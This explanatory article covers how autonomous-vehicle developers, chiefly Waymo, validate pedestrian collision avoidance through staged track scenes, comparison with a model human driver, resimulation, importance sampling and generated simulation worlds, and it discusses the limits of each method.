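Waymo's engineers get ideas for scenes from national crash databases, incidents its drivers have encountered on public roads, new driving functions that need testing, and suggestions from staff.

To build tests from crash data, Waymo starts with 37 "pre-crash" types that NHTSA recommends for testing, according to *Waymo's Closed-Course Facility*, a page from Let's Talk Autonomous Driving, a campaign that Waymo supports. A pre-crash type describes what the road users were doing just before a collision, such as one car turning left across another's path. The 37 types summarise almost 6 million police-reported crashes, an average of about 160,000 each, so they are too broad to run as tests until engineers choose the speeds, distances, lighting and road layout.

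Police reports don't help much with designing track tests. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) note in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that crash databases lack detail about how people and vehicles moved before a crash, and that some types of collision go unreported. Waymo therefore also uses dashcam video, recordings from studies of ordinary drivers, and the movements of other road users around its own cars.

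When Waymo moves into a new city, it looks for situations that its existing test scenes do not cover well. Before starting driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, it compared recordings from those areas with recordings from suburban Chandler, Arizona. The cars had encountered eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the new areas. In San Francisco, groups of more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds were 50 times as likely as in Chandler. Scooter and skateboard riders passing within 3 metres at more than 5 metres per second were 17 times as common in the new areas. Waymo's engineers added scenes in which people leave a crowd or emerge from behind double-parked vehicles. They also staged a scooter rider who starts along a crosswalk and then swerves into the car's path, and parked a pickup truck where it blocked the car's view.

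Waymo has staged strange scenes devised by its staff, with people jumping out of canvas bags and portable toilets, lying on skateboards and throwing stacks of paper in front of the sensors. Such scenes are a reasonable way to look for objects missing from the training data.

Waymo claimed more than 20,000 scenarios in the early accounts of Castle, and more than 40,000 in 2020, not counting variations. These scenarios form a library, and each new version of the software does not have to pass all of them on the track. If a crew needed ten minutes for each scene, 20,000 scenes would take 3,333 hours, or 417 eight-hour days. Instead, Waymo records staged scenes and tests later software on the recordings. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company does physical tests of new software "selectively". Outsiders can also learn little about coverage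 from the totals, because they do not know how different two scenes must be for Waymo to count them separately.

### Building and rehearsing a scene

An engineer at Waymo submits a test request with a diagram of everyone's movements, the speeds and angles, and a description of the surroundings. The engineer usually gives a range for each value, and the team runs several versions of the test within those ranges.

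Testing every combination of five car speeds, five starting distances, three levels of lighting, four outfits and three walking speeds in a pedestrian scene would take 900 runs, or 150 hours at ten minutes each. Changing one variable at a time from a standard version would take 16 runs, or less than three hours. The shorter method also makes a failure easier to explain, because only one thing has changed. But it can miss effects that depend on a combination of variables. In the IIHS clothing tests, for example, brighter street lighting hardly helped the Mazda with a dummy in white, so a team that tested lighting only with a dummy in black would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

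Kusano and colleagues reduce the number of runs by leaving out variables that should not matter. If a car pulls out of a driveway on the right, the lane nearest the driveway matters most, and it probably makes no difference whether the road has two lanes in that direction or five. The engineers do vary the parked cars, because these can hide the driveway. But if an engineer wrongly judges a variable to be irrelevant, the tests will miss the failures it causes.

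The test coordinator assigns the roles, and the team meets to review the plan, which a second coordinator also checks. The team then does dry runs with only one person or vehicle moving at a time. The team marks the point where the car must brake to avoid the place where the paths cross, and a "do-not-cross" line that the other participants must stay behind. Everyone also practises getting away after the run. Waymo developed these rules by going through each step of a test and asking what each participant could do wrong.

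### What drivers may do and what needs a dummy

Waymo calls the employees who play other road users "foxes", from "faux". They drive cars, ride bicycles, walk into the road and hold up stop signs. In a 2017 test, a fox cut in front of a Waymo minivan travelling at 45 mph. The minivan braked smoothly, but the crew's readings showed that the fox had not forced it to brake nearly hard enough, so they repeated the test several times from different angles.

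A simple formula shows what the fox can change. If the fox enters the lane *g* metres ahead and drives *Δv* metres per second slower than the minivan, the minivan needs a deceleration of at least:

*a = Δv² / (2g)*

If the fox is 10 metres ahead and travelling 10 mph slower, the minivan needs to brake at only 1 metre per second squared. Halving the gap raises that to 2, and doubling the speed difference instead raises it to 4. Doing both raises it to 8, close to an emergency stop. The formula assumes that the fox keeps a steady speed and the minivan brakes immediately. The fox can therefore start with an easy version and make it harder in steps, at speeds that both drivers know in advance.

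On a press tour, Consumer Reports watched foxes play a careless moving crew that spilled boxes from a truck into the road. The minivan stopped, waited for an oncoming car and drove around the boxes. The foxes repeated the scene twice with slightly different timing.

Waymo, Nuro, Aurora and the start-up Voyage all describe using trained test staff for this work rather than hired stunt drivers, although Waabi, a competitor that also develops self-driving trucks, compares it to coordinating a film stunt. Waymo's staff train in the classroom and on the track, and take refresher courses. Its drivers do not need to come dangerously close to each other, because engineers can later change positions and speeds in the recording to make the encounter more urgent.

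Waymo uses mannequins when a scene would be too hazardous for people. Aurora uses dummies to stage scenes such as a cyclist swerving into the truck's lane to avoid an opening car door. Nuro uses moving platforms.

Voyage, which ran self-driving cars in retirement villages, relied on people for a surprising amount of its testing. In *Self-driving cars for dummies helps put autonomy revolution to the test*, Rudgard describes watching employees hide in bushes beside a San Jose car park and step out in front of a car with nobody at the wheel. When the timing was tighter, Voyage used a remote-controlled robot made for American football tackling practice that looked like a large black bin on wheels. Voyage's founder, Oliver Cameron, claimed that the purpose-built dummies used by companies such as Uber cost "literally millions of dollars".

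Neither of Voyage's methods fully tests how the car responds to pedestrians. The robot tests whether the car stops for a large moving object, but not whether it recognises a person. Employees give the car real people to recognise, but one of them told Rudgard that he had got used to the work and knew how the car would react. Someone with that experience may unconsciously step out a little early, giving the car more time than a stranger would.

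### A pedestrian leaving a group

In one of the scenes Waymo added for San Francisco, a pedestrian suddenly leaves a group and walks into the car's path. Waymo varied the place (mid-block or in a crosswalk), the car's route (straight on or turning), and whether one person or several crossed. This is hard for tracking software, which must follow each person separately while they stand close together, then detect when one starts to move.

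The following speeds and distances are illustrative. A car approaches at 25 mph (11.2 metres per second) and can brake at 7 metres per second squared, so it needs 8.9 metres to stop. The group stands 1.6 metres to the side of its path. The test team wants the software to have exactly one second between the pedestrian's first step and the last moment when braking would still prevent a collision. With *T* as that second, the pedestrian must start when the car is this far away:

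*D = v·T + v² / (2a) = 11.2 + 8.9 = 20.1 metres*

If the car does not brake, it arrives 1.8 seconds later. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second has by then covered 2.5 metres and reached the middle of the car's path. Small departures from the plan change how much time the software has:

| What happens | Time left to start braking |
|---|---|
| Everything goes to plan | 1.0 s |
| The pedestrian starts 0.1 seconds late | 0.9 s |
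| The car is travelling at 26 mph | 0.9 s |
| The car is travelling at 24 mph | 1.1 s |
| The car has slowed to 20 mph because of the group | 1.6 s |

Suppose the team wants to know whether a new version of the software reacts a tenth of a second sooner than the old one. If the pedestrian's start can vary by 0.05 seconds either way, the timing of two runs can differ by a tenth of a second, which is enough to hide the improvement. The tolerance therefore has to be tighter than 0.05 seconds. In that time, the car travels 56 centimetres and the pedestrian 7. An error of half a mile per hour in the car's speed has about the same effect, and the two errors can add up. A person who starts on a spoken cue is unlikely to be consistent enough, so a dummy on a powered platform, triggered by the car's position, is more likely to work. The team can also record the timing of each run and discard those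 outside the tolerance.

The last row of the table is correct because an ADS deserves credit for slowing down near a group, but the choice of trigger affects how much credit it gets. If the car slows to 20 mph, the software has 1.6 seconds when the dummy is triggered at a distance of 20.1 metres, but only about 1.2 seconds when it is triggered with the car 1.8 seconds away, because the car is then closer when the dummy starts to move.

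This scene also shows why the last moments need a dummy. If a real person might end up in the car's path, an alert safety driver who needs half a second to react must decide to brake when the car is still 14.5 metres away. The car goes from 20.1 to 14.5 metres away in half a second, so the driver has to take over halfway through the second that the team wants to test. A real participant should therefore stop at the do-not-cross line, short of the path, but then the team cannot find out whether the car would have stopped for someone who kept walking. With a soft mannequin, the safety driver can let the software continue until the car stops or hits it.

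### Whether a failure blocks a release

Waymo first installs new software on a few vehicles, which its most experienced drivers test on the track. Aurora and Voyage tested in simulation and then on a closed course before testing on public roads. If something unexpected happened on the road, Voyage changed the software and started again in simulation.

A serious failure at this stage presumably sends the software back to the engineers. Waymo's formal test of collision avoidance, which Kusano and colleagues describe, instead compares the software with a model of a sober human driver who is watching the hazard. The engineers run the new software in simulation on recordings of staged scenes and on some fully simulated scenes. The software must do at least as well as the model on both collisions and serious injuries, within each group of similar scenes and across all scenes with pedestrians and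 cyclists.

One failed scene does not block a release under this rule. Suppose a group has 200 scenes in which pedestrians step out from behind parked vehicles, and the model driver hits the pedestrian in 20 of them. The new software passes if it hits the pedestrian in 18, even if the model driver would have avoided five of those collisions. Kusano and colleagues consider it impractical to outperform the model in every version of every scene, partly because the model is always given the best result from braking, swerving left or swerving right, whereas a person has to choose one. That is a fair reason not to require perfection, but engineers should still examine the five collisions the model would have avoided.

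The software has to meet a stricter criterion in scenes with pedestrians and cyclists, because the model driver it must match reacts faster there than in scenes with vehicles. Waymo counts a collision with a pedestrian as a serious-injury event if the estimated probability of serious injury is at least 10% for an adult or 1.5% for a child.

Before driverless service begins in a new area, Waymo also repeats about 70 scenes on the track with the candidate software and soft mannequins. These runs mainly check the simulator. Waymo accepts it if the simulation produces at least as many collisions as the track, and if the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one in most runs. (A simulated car that is further ahead has braked later, so the simulation errs on the cautious side.)

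This check is useful but limited. It compares total collisions, so the simulator could pass even if it predicted five collisions in one set of scenes and the real car had five in a different set. The sample is also small. If the simulator underestimated the risk of a collision in 1% of scenes, 70 scenes chosen at random would include none of them about half the time.

Waymo does not rely on track testing alone to approve a release. Waymo's *Safe to deploy* (2025) lists twelve readiness criteria and argues that no single method can establish safety. In a statement on a US Senate committee's website, Waymo similarly lists closed-course testing among several methods that it judges against internal acceptance criteria.

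CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), written by Zoox, explains that the company uses closed courses for "perception-sensitive scenarios" that are hard to simulate accurately and seldom appear in recorded drives. Before any safety-relevant change, Zoox estimates the total rate of collisions, injuries and deaths from the software, the vehicle and the fleet's operations, and goes ahead only if the estimate meets its targets. The text does not explain how a failed track run changes the estimate. Zoox's taxi has no steering wheel or pedals, so the company relied more on analysis and simulation than on long supervised drives, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026). Axios also notes that the framework reflects Zoox's own assumptions and is not an independent certification.

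The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) points out that Zoox published the framework three weeks after recalling every robotaxi it owned. That recall followed the drive into heavy smoke at a fire scene. Smoke fits Zoox's description of what a closed course is for, because it is rare on the road and affects cameras and lidar in ways that are difficult to simulate. Zoox does not say whether it had staged smoke before the incident, so the recall could reflect a missing smoke test or one that was too easy.

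### The dispute over track tests

Waabi argues that closed-course testing "falls short" because scenes take too long to set up and are hard to repeat exactly, a track has too few kinds of people and vehicles, and the most dangerous situations are off limits. It also calls dummies "fundamentally unrealistic". Waabi benefits if people lose confidence in ordinary track tests, because it promotes its own alternative, in which software adds simulated road users to a real truck's sensor readings.

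Waabi is right that staging is slow. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo state that they cannot run a large number of track tests for every software release. Waabi's objection that staged tests are hard to repeat is strong for people on foot, as the timing example shows, but weaker for dummies on powered platforms. Waabi concedes that special rigs help with repeatability but considers them expensive.

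How realistic a dummy needs to be depends on what the team wants to learn. A team can't use Voyage's tackling robot to test whether a car recognises a pedestrian. The standard dummies used in independent tests imitate a person's appearance and radar reflection much better, but they don't turn round or hesitate at the kerb as real people do. A real person is the most realistic pedestrian, but can't safely stay in the car's path. Developers can partly get around this by using people to test recognition and early reactions, and dummies to test the final second, but neither test then covers the whole encounter.

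Waymo stages pedestrians stepping into traffic on a closed track by using soft mannequins and letting the car hit them. Waabi therefore goes too far when it suggests that such scenes cannot be tested on a track. Its objection is stronger for high-speed crashes, and Kusano and colleagues agree that some scenes are too dangerous to stage. Others are impractical because they need a particular junction or a light-rail train. Waymo simulates those scenes entirely.

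Waymo's main argument for keeping its tracks is that engineers can test the real vehicle on them. A staged run uses the actual sensors, computer and brakes, including any faults the engineers did not know about and so could not have simulated. Waymo also drives its cars through rain tunnels and over potholes, and tests them in thermal chambers. Voyage once planned to heat part of a car's computer to 89°C to see whether it would keep working.

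Track tests were especially important for checking perception in Waymo's early years. In 2017 most of its simulations skipped object recognition and gave the software pedestrians already identified, so they could reveal bad planning but not a failure to detect someone. By 2022 Waymo was feeding recorded or simulated sensor data to the software, which made simulation a better test of perception. This reduces the need to stage every scene physically, but it adds a reason for some track runs, because a company that relies on simulated sensor readings has to check them against real ones.

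Having a scene in the library does not guarantee that the car will handle every version of it on the road. In 2022, Waymo was already staging pedestrians who appear from behind parked vehicles, but its car still hit the girl in Santa Monica in 2026. Staging a scene also helps only if the team uses it to check the right thing. Before the Tempe crash, Uber staged mid-block crossings to train its safety drivers but left those crossings out of its path prediction.

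Developers publish very few pass rates, which makes the dispute hard to settle. Nuro, Aurora and Zoox's summary all describe test scenes without giving the number of runs or failures. A useful record would list, for each scene and software version, how many times the car ran it, at what speeds, and how often it hit the dummy or needed the safety driver to intervene.

Demonstrations are weak evidence of how well a car handles rare situations. Consumer Reports saw Waymo's minivan handle a series of scenes without difficulty, but Waymo had chosen the scenes, and Stephanie Villegas, who ran the tests at Castle, would not say how many times her team repeats each one.

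## Simulation of rare and dangerous situations

Serious collisions are too rare to measure through road driving alone. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) cite estimates in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* that automated vehicles would have to drive more than 10 billion miles to show statistically that they prevent fatal crashes. In simulation, Waymo runs new software through thousands of scenes within hours, far faster than on a track, and a simulated pedestrian can stay in the car's path until impact.

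Whether a simulation can reveal a missed pedestrian depends on which parts of the car's software it runs and what data it gives them.

### What each kind of simulation can test

In resimulation, engineers run new software on recorded sensor data. The perception software processes real camera images and lidar points, so engineers can check whether the new version still misses a pedestrian that the old one missed. Uber used this method after the Tempe crash. Waymo also replays large amounts of past driving to find failures its engineers had not anticipated and situations that the previous version handled better.

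Resimulation can also estimate what would have happened if a safety driver had not taken over. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) used it this way in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* for the 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove in 2019. The cars had 18 actual contacts with other road users or objects, most of them minor, and 29 more only in simulation.

The method becomes less reliable as the simulated car departs from the recorded route. If new software brakes at 3 metres per second squared for two seconds where the recorded car kept a steady speed, the simulated car ends up 6 metres further back, and the recorded images show the street from the wrong place. From the new position, a parked van might hide a pedestrian who was in plain view in the recording. Recorded people also don't react to what the simulated car does. A pedestrian who waited for the real car to pass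 will still wait when the simulated car stops for them.

A simpler kind of simulator skips perception and gives the planning software a list of objects with exact positions, types and speeds. It is useful for testing plans and needs far less computing. Communications of the ACM reports that, in Waymo's early years, as many as 25,000 virtual cars drove up to 8 million miles a day, for a total of 2.5 billion miles. In 2017, most of Waymo's simulations skipped perception in this way.

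A simulator that gives the driving software a list of correctly labeled objects can hide perception failures like the one in the Tempe crash. It would have labeled Elaine Herzberg a pedestrian throughout, so Uber's software would not have discarded her tracking history and might have braked in time. Engineers can add random misses and label changes to the list, but to do this realistically they already need to know how the perception software fails.

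Other simulators generate synthetic camera images and lidar points, which the perception software processes as it would real sensor data. These simulators can reveal when the software misses a pedestrian, but only if the synthetic data include whatever causes the miss.

In mixed-reality testing, a real car drives on a track among simulated road users. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes tests in which a Lincoln running Autoware drove on a highway track and an urban track while a traffic simulator kept virtual cars synchronised with it. Synchronised positions are enough to test how the car plans around traffic, but to test perception, the virtual road users must also appear in the sensor readings.

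Waabi runs mixed-reality tests on its trucks. In *The ultimate driving test for AI*, Urtasun (2025) explains that a simulator on the truck's own computer alters the live camera and lidar readings within a few milliseconds. The perception software then has to detect a virtual child running out from behind a parked car, and the real brakes have to stop the truck. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, has announced plans to let outside researchers run mixed-reality tests remotely.

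| Method | What the perception software receives | Can it reveal a missed pedestrian? |
|---|---|---|
| Resimulation | Real recorded readings | Yes, while the simulated car stays close to the recorded route |
| Object-list simulation | Nothing | No |
| Synthetic sensor data | Generated images and lidar points | Yes, if the data reproduce the cause of the miss |
| Mixed reality, positions only | Real readings without the virtual people | No |
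| Mixed reality, altered readings | Real readings with virtual people added | Yes, if the virtual people look real enough to the sensors |

### Making a staged scene urgent

Waymo's collision avoidance testing usually starts with a recording from the track or the road. Engineers rebuild the scene in the simulator, then change the positions or speeds of the other road users until the car has to brake or swerve urgently.

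They then compare the software with the model of a sober, attentive driver, which Waymo calls NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". According to Kusano and colleagues, the model's response time depends on how quickly the hazard becomes obvious:

*response time = a + b × (time from the first surprising sign to a clear hazard)*

Waymo fits *a* and *b* to recordings of human drivers who were looking at the road. Lowering *a* makes the model driver react faster and the test stricter. Engineers follow written rules to mark the two moments by hand, so the result depends partly on their judgement.

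Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues give the model's braking values in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. Its deceleration rises by 30 metres per second squared every second until it reaches 8.3 metres per second squared, which takes 0.28 seconds. The model can also swerve towards a point 4 metres to the side. These values come mostly from human crashes and near-crashes.

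Suppose a car is travelling at 25 mph when a pedestrian appears in its path. For illustration, the model driver responds after 0.8 seconds and the new software after 0.5 seconds, and both brake as described above without swerving. The engineers move the pedestrian closer in steps:

| Distance when the pedestrian appears | Model driver | New software |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | Stops in time | Stops in time |
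| 16 m | Hits at 13 mph | Stops in time |
| 12 m | Hits at 22 mph | Hits at 15 mph |
| 5 m | Hits at 25 mph | Hits at 25 mph |

Only scenes in the two middle rows show a difference between the software and the model driver. Waymo therefore collects few scenes that are very easy or impossible. To check that a group of scenes is useful, its engineers run the model driver with several response times. If the collision rate hardly changes, they add more scenes.

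This makes the comparison efficient, but it can miss perception failures. The model driver always sees the pedestrian at 25 metres, while a detector might miss someone in an unusual coat at that distance. Kusano and colleagues leave such failures in easy scenes to Waymo's other methods, including hazard analysis and replaying past driving.

Moving a recorded pedestrian also changes what the sensors should record. With the lidar spacing used in the earlier calculations, a person returns about 56 points at 25 metres and 136 at 16 metres. If the simulator moves the pedestrian from 25 metres to 16, it has to generate the extra 80 points, which no sensor measured.

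The model driver starts with the speed and position of Waymo's car, so the comparison tests only the emergency response, not whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly. If Waymo used this model for its 14 mph estimate in the Santa Monica collision, the model driver was also travelling at 17 mph when the girl appeared.

### Fatal crashes in Chandler

Waymo published its first large set of results of this kind in 2021. Scanlon and colleagues requested records of all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them without knowing who would use the reconstructions or why. Scanlon and colleagues then left out roads where Waymo's cars could not drive and road users that a Waymo car could not stand in for, such as pedestrians and heavy trucks. This left 72 crashes.

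Researchers replaced one driver at a time with a simulated Waymo car, in 91 runs. In 52 of these, the car replaced the driver whose unexpected action had started the conflict, and it avoided all 52 crashes. That result follows largely from the design of the test, because drivers had caused many of these crashes by speeding or running a red light, which Waymo programs its cars not to do.

In the other 39 runs, the simulated car had to respond to someone else's mistake. It avoided the collision in 32 (82%) and made it less severe in four (10%). The outcome was unchanged in the remaining three, in which another vehicle hit the car from behind.

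Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) reports that 20 of the 91 simulations involved a pedestrian or cyclist. The four less severe collisions all involved a vehicle turning across the car's path, so the car presumably avoided all 20 pedestrians and cyclists. With only 20 cases, a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%. Scanlon and colleagues ran each case only once and did not vary the uncertain details. A police report may record where a pedestrian was walking, but it seldom gives the exact moment they stepped out and does not describe how their clothing reflected laser pulses.

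### Waymo against the model driver

In 2022, Waymo added the model driver to the Chandler study, in a paper that SAE International, an engineering association, published four years later. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, used the 16 Chandler cases in which the simulated car had needed to brake or swerve urgently:

| Result in 16 conflicts | Waymo's software | Model driver |
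|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

The model driver reduced the severity of five more collisions and had no effect on one. Waymo's software reduced the risk of serious injury more than the model driver did in every case, according to Scanlon and colleagues.

The difference in prevented collisions comes from only two crashes. With 16 cases, a score of 75% is compatible with a true rate between about 48% and 93%. The injury figures are stronger evidence because they also reflect how much each driver slowed down. All these results come from software that is now at least four years old.

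In 2021 Waymo wrote that its car had avoided the "vast majority" of the 32 collisions without urgent braking or swerving. That claim is now in doubt, because the later study found that 12 of the same 32 cases needed an urgent manoeuvre. If that is right, the car avoided 20 of the 32 collisions, or 63%, without one.

Before starting driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, Waymo used a much larger set of more than 13,000 scenes, 48% of which involved pedestrians or cyclists. Kusano and colleagues divided the scenes into 35 groups and report that the software met the criteria for both collisions and serious injuries. They do not publish the number of collisions, so outsiders cannot tell how easily the software passed. Waymo also reran the whole set with simulated light fog, which its cars have to handle in those cities.

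The simulator's results vary between runs because its programs can exchange messages in a different order. Kusano and colleagues repeated the evaluation about ten times with the same software. In 95% of comparisons, a group's collision score changed by no more than 1.5% of the scenes in that group. An average group has about 370 scenes, so a change of five collisions could be due to chance.

In one group of simulated pedestrian crossings, the new software version had more collisions than the previous one. Engineers found that the old version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. This changed the timing of the encounter, so some simulated pedestrians who would previously have just missed the car now collided with it. The model driver, which inherits the car's movements, also had more collisions. Waymo judged the new behaviour safer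 and did no further tests. That judgement is sensible, but the case shows that collision counts need interpretation, and outsiders have to rely on Waymo to interpret them.

### Searching for failures

A fixed set of scenes tests only the situations engineers have chosen. To look for failures in other situations, they can run a parameter sweep, which tries every combination of chosen values for speed, distance and other settings. Eight settings with ten values each require 100 million runs. Kusano and colleagues estimate that testing all possible appearances of objects could require hundreds to thousands of times as many scenes as they use.

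An optimisation program needs fewer runs because it uses each result to choose the next one. It might score a run by the smallest gap between the car and the pedestrian. If the gap shrinks from 3 metres to 2 when the pedestrian starts 0.2 seconds later, the program tries an even later start, and continues until the car hits them. To look for missed pedestrians, engineers could instead have the program vary details such as the light, clothing or posture to lower the detector's confidence score.

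The result is a list of collisions with no indication of how likely they are. Some may be absurd, such as a pedestrian who swerves to hit a car that is trying to avoid them. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) describes a search that changes the paths of all the road users in a scene but penalises changes that take them far from ordinary behaviour. The search measures this distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A larger penalty makes the collisions more believable, but the search finds fewer of them.

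Developers can also check generated crashes against real ones. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) makes this comparison for a generator called CrashSim. In real crashes, the other driver typically brakes harder as the collision approaches. In crashes from two earlier generators, LD-scene and Strive, the other vehicle mostly keeps accelerating into the test car. CrashSim reproduces the braking better, according to its own developers' evaluation. Tuning a car against vehicles that keep accelerating may make it better at avoiding a danger that rarely occurs on real roads.

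Searches that adapt to the software give each version different scenes, so engineers cannot compare the versions' scores directly. Waymo therefore uses a fixed set of scenes to compare versions and searches for new failures separately.

### Recovering a crash rate from dangerous runs

Importance sampling makes dangerous situations common in the simulator, then corrects for having done so. Engineers give each collision a weight:

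*weight = probability in ordinary traffic / probability in the test*

They add up the weights of all the collisions and divide by the number of runs.

Suppose pedestrians step into the road at different times before a car arrives. These figures are invented for the example:

| Pedestrian steps out | Share in ordinary traffic | Chance of a collision | Share of test runs | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
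| More than 3 s before the car arrives | 99.89% | 0% | 20% | 5.0 |
| 1.5 to 3 s before | 0.10% | 1% | 40% | 0.0025 |
| Less than 1.5 s before | 0.01% | 40% | 40% | 0.00025 |

The true collision rate is 0.001 × 0.01 + 0.0001 × 0.4 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000 encounters. The engineers don't know the collision chances in advance, so they do 1,000 test runs. On average, they get four collisions in the second row and 160 in the third. The raw collision rate of 16.4% is useless as an estimate for the road, but the weights correct it:

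*(4 × 0.0025 + 160 × 0.00025) / 1,000 = 0.00005*

If the engineers had run 1,000 ordinary encounters instead, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no collision. They would have needed about 1.5 million of them to get an equally precise estimate.

The estimated rate is only as accurate as the traffic figures used to calculate it. If pedestrians step out at the last moment in 0.03% of encounters rather than the assumed 0.01%, the true rate is 2.6 times the estimate.

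A perception failure in an easy scene is harder to find. If the detector misses one in 100,000 of the pedestrians who step out early, the true collision rate rises by a fifth, but the 200 test runs in the first row will almost certainly not include such a miss. If one did occur, its weight of 5 would raise the estimate to more than 80 times the true rate. Importance sampling therefore works well only if engineers already know roughly which situations are dangerous.

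Choosing the dangerous runs becomes difficult when a simulation includes many road users. If a simulator doubles the probability of 20 separate actions, the weight of a run that contains all of them is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. A few runs with unusually large weights can then dominate the estimate. Feng and colleagues limited this problem by letting virtual cars make dangerous moves only at selected moments and behave normally the rest of the time.

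Dense reinforcement learning trains a network to choose when to cause crashes in simulation. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Most moments in traffic contain no information about crashes, so the method removes them from the training data. In one experiment, this discarded 99.3% of the time steps. The network learned to cause crashes, while a standard method trained on all the data did not.

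On a simulated two-lane highway, the tested driving model crashed in about one in 6.3 million ordinary drives of 400 metres. It crashed in one in 312 drives among the trained virtual cars. After weighting, the two methods agreed on the crash rate within the precision of the experiment. Feng and colleagues needed 190 million ordinary drives to estimate that rate to within 30%, but an average of 91,000 with the trained cars. At a simulated German roundabout, the number of drives needed fell from 8.9 million to 3,760.

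These savings are real, but the trained road users were vehicles, not pedestrians. The weighting also reproduces the crash rate of the simulated traffic, so if the simulated drivers are more careful than real ones, the method gives a precise answer that is too low. Two of the researchers, Liu and Feng (2024), later warned in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that inaccurate simulations can make a car appear either safer or more dangerous than it is. They added that importance sampling can become severely inefficient in complex scenes. Perception makes this worse, because a dangerous series of wrong labels is much rarer than a single wrong label.

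### Generated driving worlds

Engineers used to build most simulated streets by hand or reconstruct them from recorded drives. Reconstruction works well near the recorded route but produces visible errors further away, where no camera recorded the scene. A generative model fills in the missing parts using patterns learned from other video.

Waymo (2026) announced such a system, the Waymo World Model, in February. Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that was trained on a very large collection of videos and generates interactive three-dimensional environments. Waymo then trained the model further to produce lidar data as well as camera images, in the form its own sensors would record.

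Engineers can control the generated world in three ways. They can change how the Waymo car drives, to see what would have happened if it had continued instead of yielding. They can rearrange the road, the traffic lights and the other road users. They can also use words to request changes such as fog or night. Waymo's examples include a flooded cul-de-sac, an elephant and a pedestrian in a Tyrannosaurus costume. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation with both camera and lidar data.

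The costumed pedestrian is a good test of unfamiliar shapes. If the software fails to detect the figure in simulation, engineers have a reason to stage the scene with a real costume. Successful detection is weaker evidence, because the model has to infer how a padded costume would reflect laser pulses and may generate a cleaner outline than a real lidar would record. Waymo claims that dashcam videos give the "highest degree of realism and factuality". This is plausible for the images, but a dashcam does not record lidar data, so the model has to infer that too.

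The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that Waymo announced the model without benchmark results or an independent evaluation. Urtasun calls the realism of Waabi's simulator "groundbreaking" but gives no measurement of how much its altered sensor readings differ from real ones. Both companies may have such measurements, but until they publish them, outsiders can't tell how far to trust a simulated detection.

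### Measuring the gap to real sensors

A realistic picture is not enough, because a detector may respond to details that people don't notice. The direct test is to run the same detector on real recordings and on simulated copies of them. Suppose engineers do this for 1,000 pedestrians:

| | Found in the simulated copy | Missed in the simulated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the real recording | 965 | 15 |
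| Missed in the real recording | 15 | 5 |

The detector misses 2% of pedestrians in both the real and simulated sets, so the average gap between simulation and reality is zero. But the simulator reproduces only five of the 20 real misses. Engineers who used it to learn which pedestrians the detector misses would mostly study the wrong ones. Developers should therefore report how often the real and simulated results agree for the same pedestrian, with separate figures for children, people in darkness and partly hidden people.

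Waymo checks its simulator against about 70 track runs. The check compares only collisions and the cars' positions, and it allows the simulated car to be ahead of the real one, so two errors can cancel out. The simulator gives each software module a processing time that the real module exceeds only 5% of the time. The modules are rarely all so slow at once, so the simulated car normally reacts a little later than the real one would, which makes the test cautious.

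Suppose these delays add 0.2 seconds in a synthetic scene, while unrealistically clean images let the detector find the mannequin 0.15 seconds too early. The simulated car still brakes 0.05 seconds later than the real one, which puts it about half a metre farther forward at 25 mph. It therefore passes the check despite detecting the mannequin too early. In a darker scene, clean images might make detection half a second too early, more than the added delay could offset. Comparing when the detector first finds the mannequin on the track and in simulation would expose this error.

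The track comparison also relies on soft mannequins, so Waymo has no equally direct check for the 52% of its San Francisco and Phoenix scenes that involve other vehicles.

### Failures that nobody modelled

Simulation can still reveal failures that engineers did not expect. If they have modelled rain, a parked van and a running child correctly, they may discover that the combination makes the tracker fail, although none of the three does so alone. But the simulator cannot reproduce an effect that is missing from its model. If it adds smoke to the camera images but lets lidar pulses pass through unaffected, the simulated car will detect a firefighter whom a real car would miss, and running more simulations will not correct the error.

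The Cruise crash would have been especially hard to find in simulation. The simulation would have needed a woman landing in front of the car after another vehicle hit her, with her body mostly out of the lidars' view, and software that kept running after the impact. Scanlon and colleagues count only the first collision, and Kusano and colleagues leave out later conflicts caused by the car's evasive manoeuvre. Both choices are reasonable for comparing emergency braking, but a test that stops at first contact cannot show whether the car then drags someone.

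Waymo's collision avoidance tests also leave out sensor failures, such as the displaced and frozen cameras that Possenti and colleagues simulate. Waymo assesses sensor failures with other methods.

Kusano and colleagues measured part of the gap in scene coverage by reviewing 419 events in which a safety driver had taken over and resimulation predicted a collision that someone else had started. The existing scenes did not cover 106 of these events, or 25%. In 46 of the 106, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way the engineers had not anticipated. Waymo added scenes for all the missing types, which should help with similar events in future. However, the review included only events in which a safety driver took over, so it left out any case where neither the driver nor the software noticed a pedestrian and the car happened to pass without touching them.

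## Deciding when a system may drive on public roads

Every kind of test leaves some failures undiscovered, so a developer has to decide whether the remaining risk is small enough for public roads. In some places a regulator has to agree. The most direct evidence would be a long record of driving without a serious crash, but deaths are so rare per mile that no developer can drive enough miles before release to build one.

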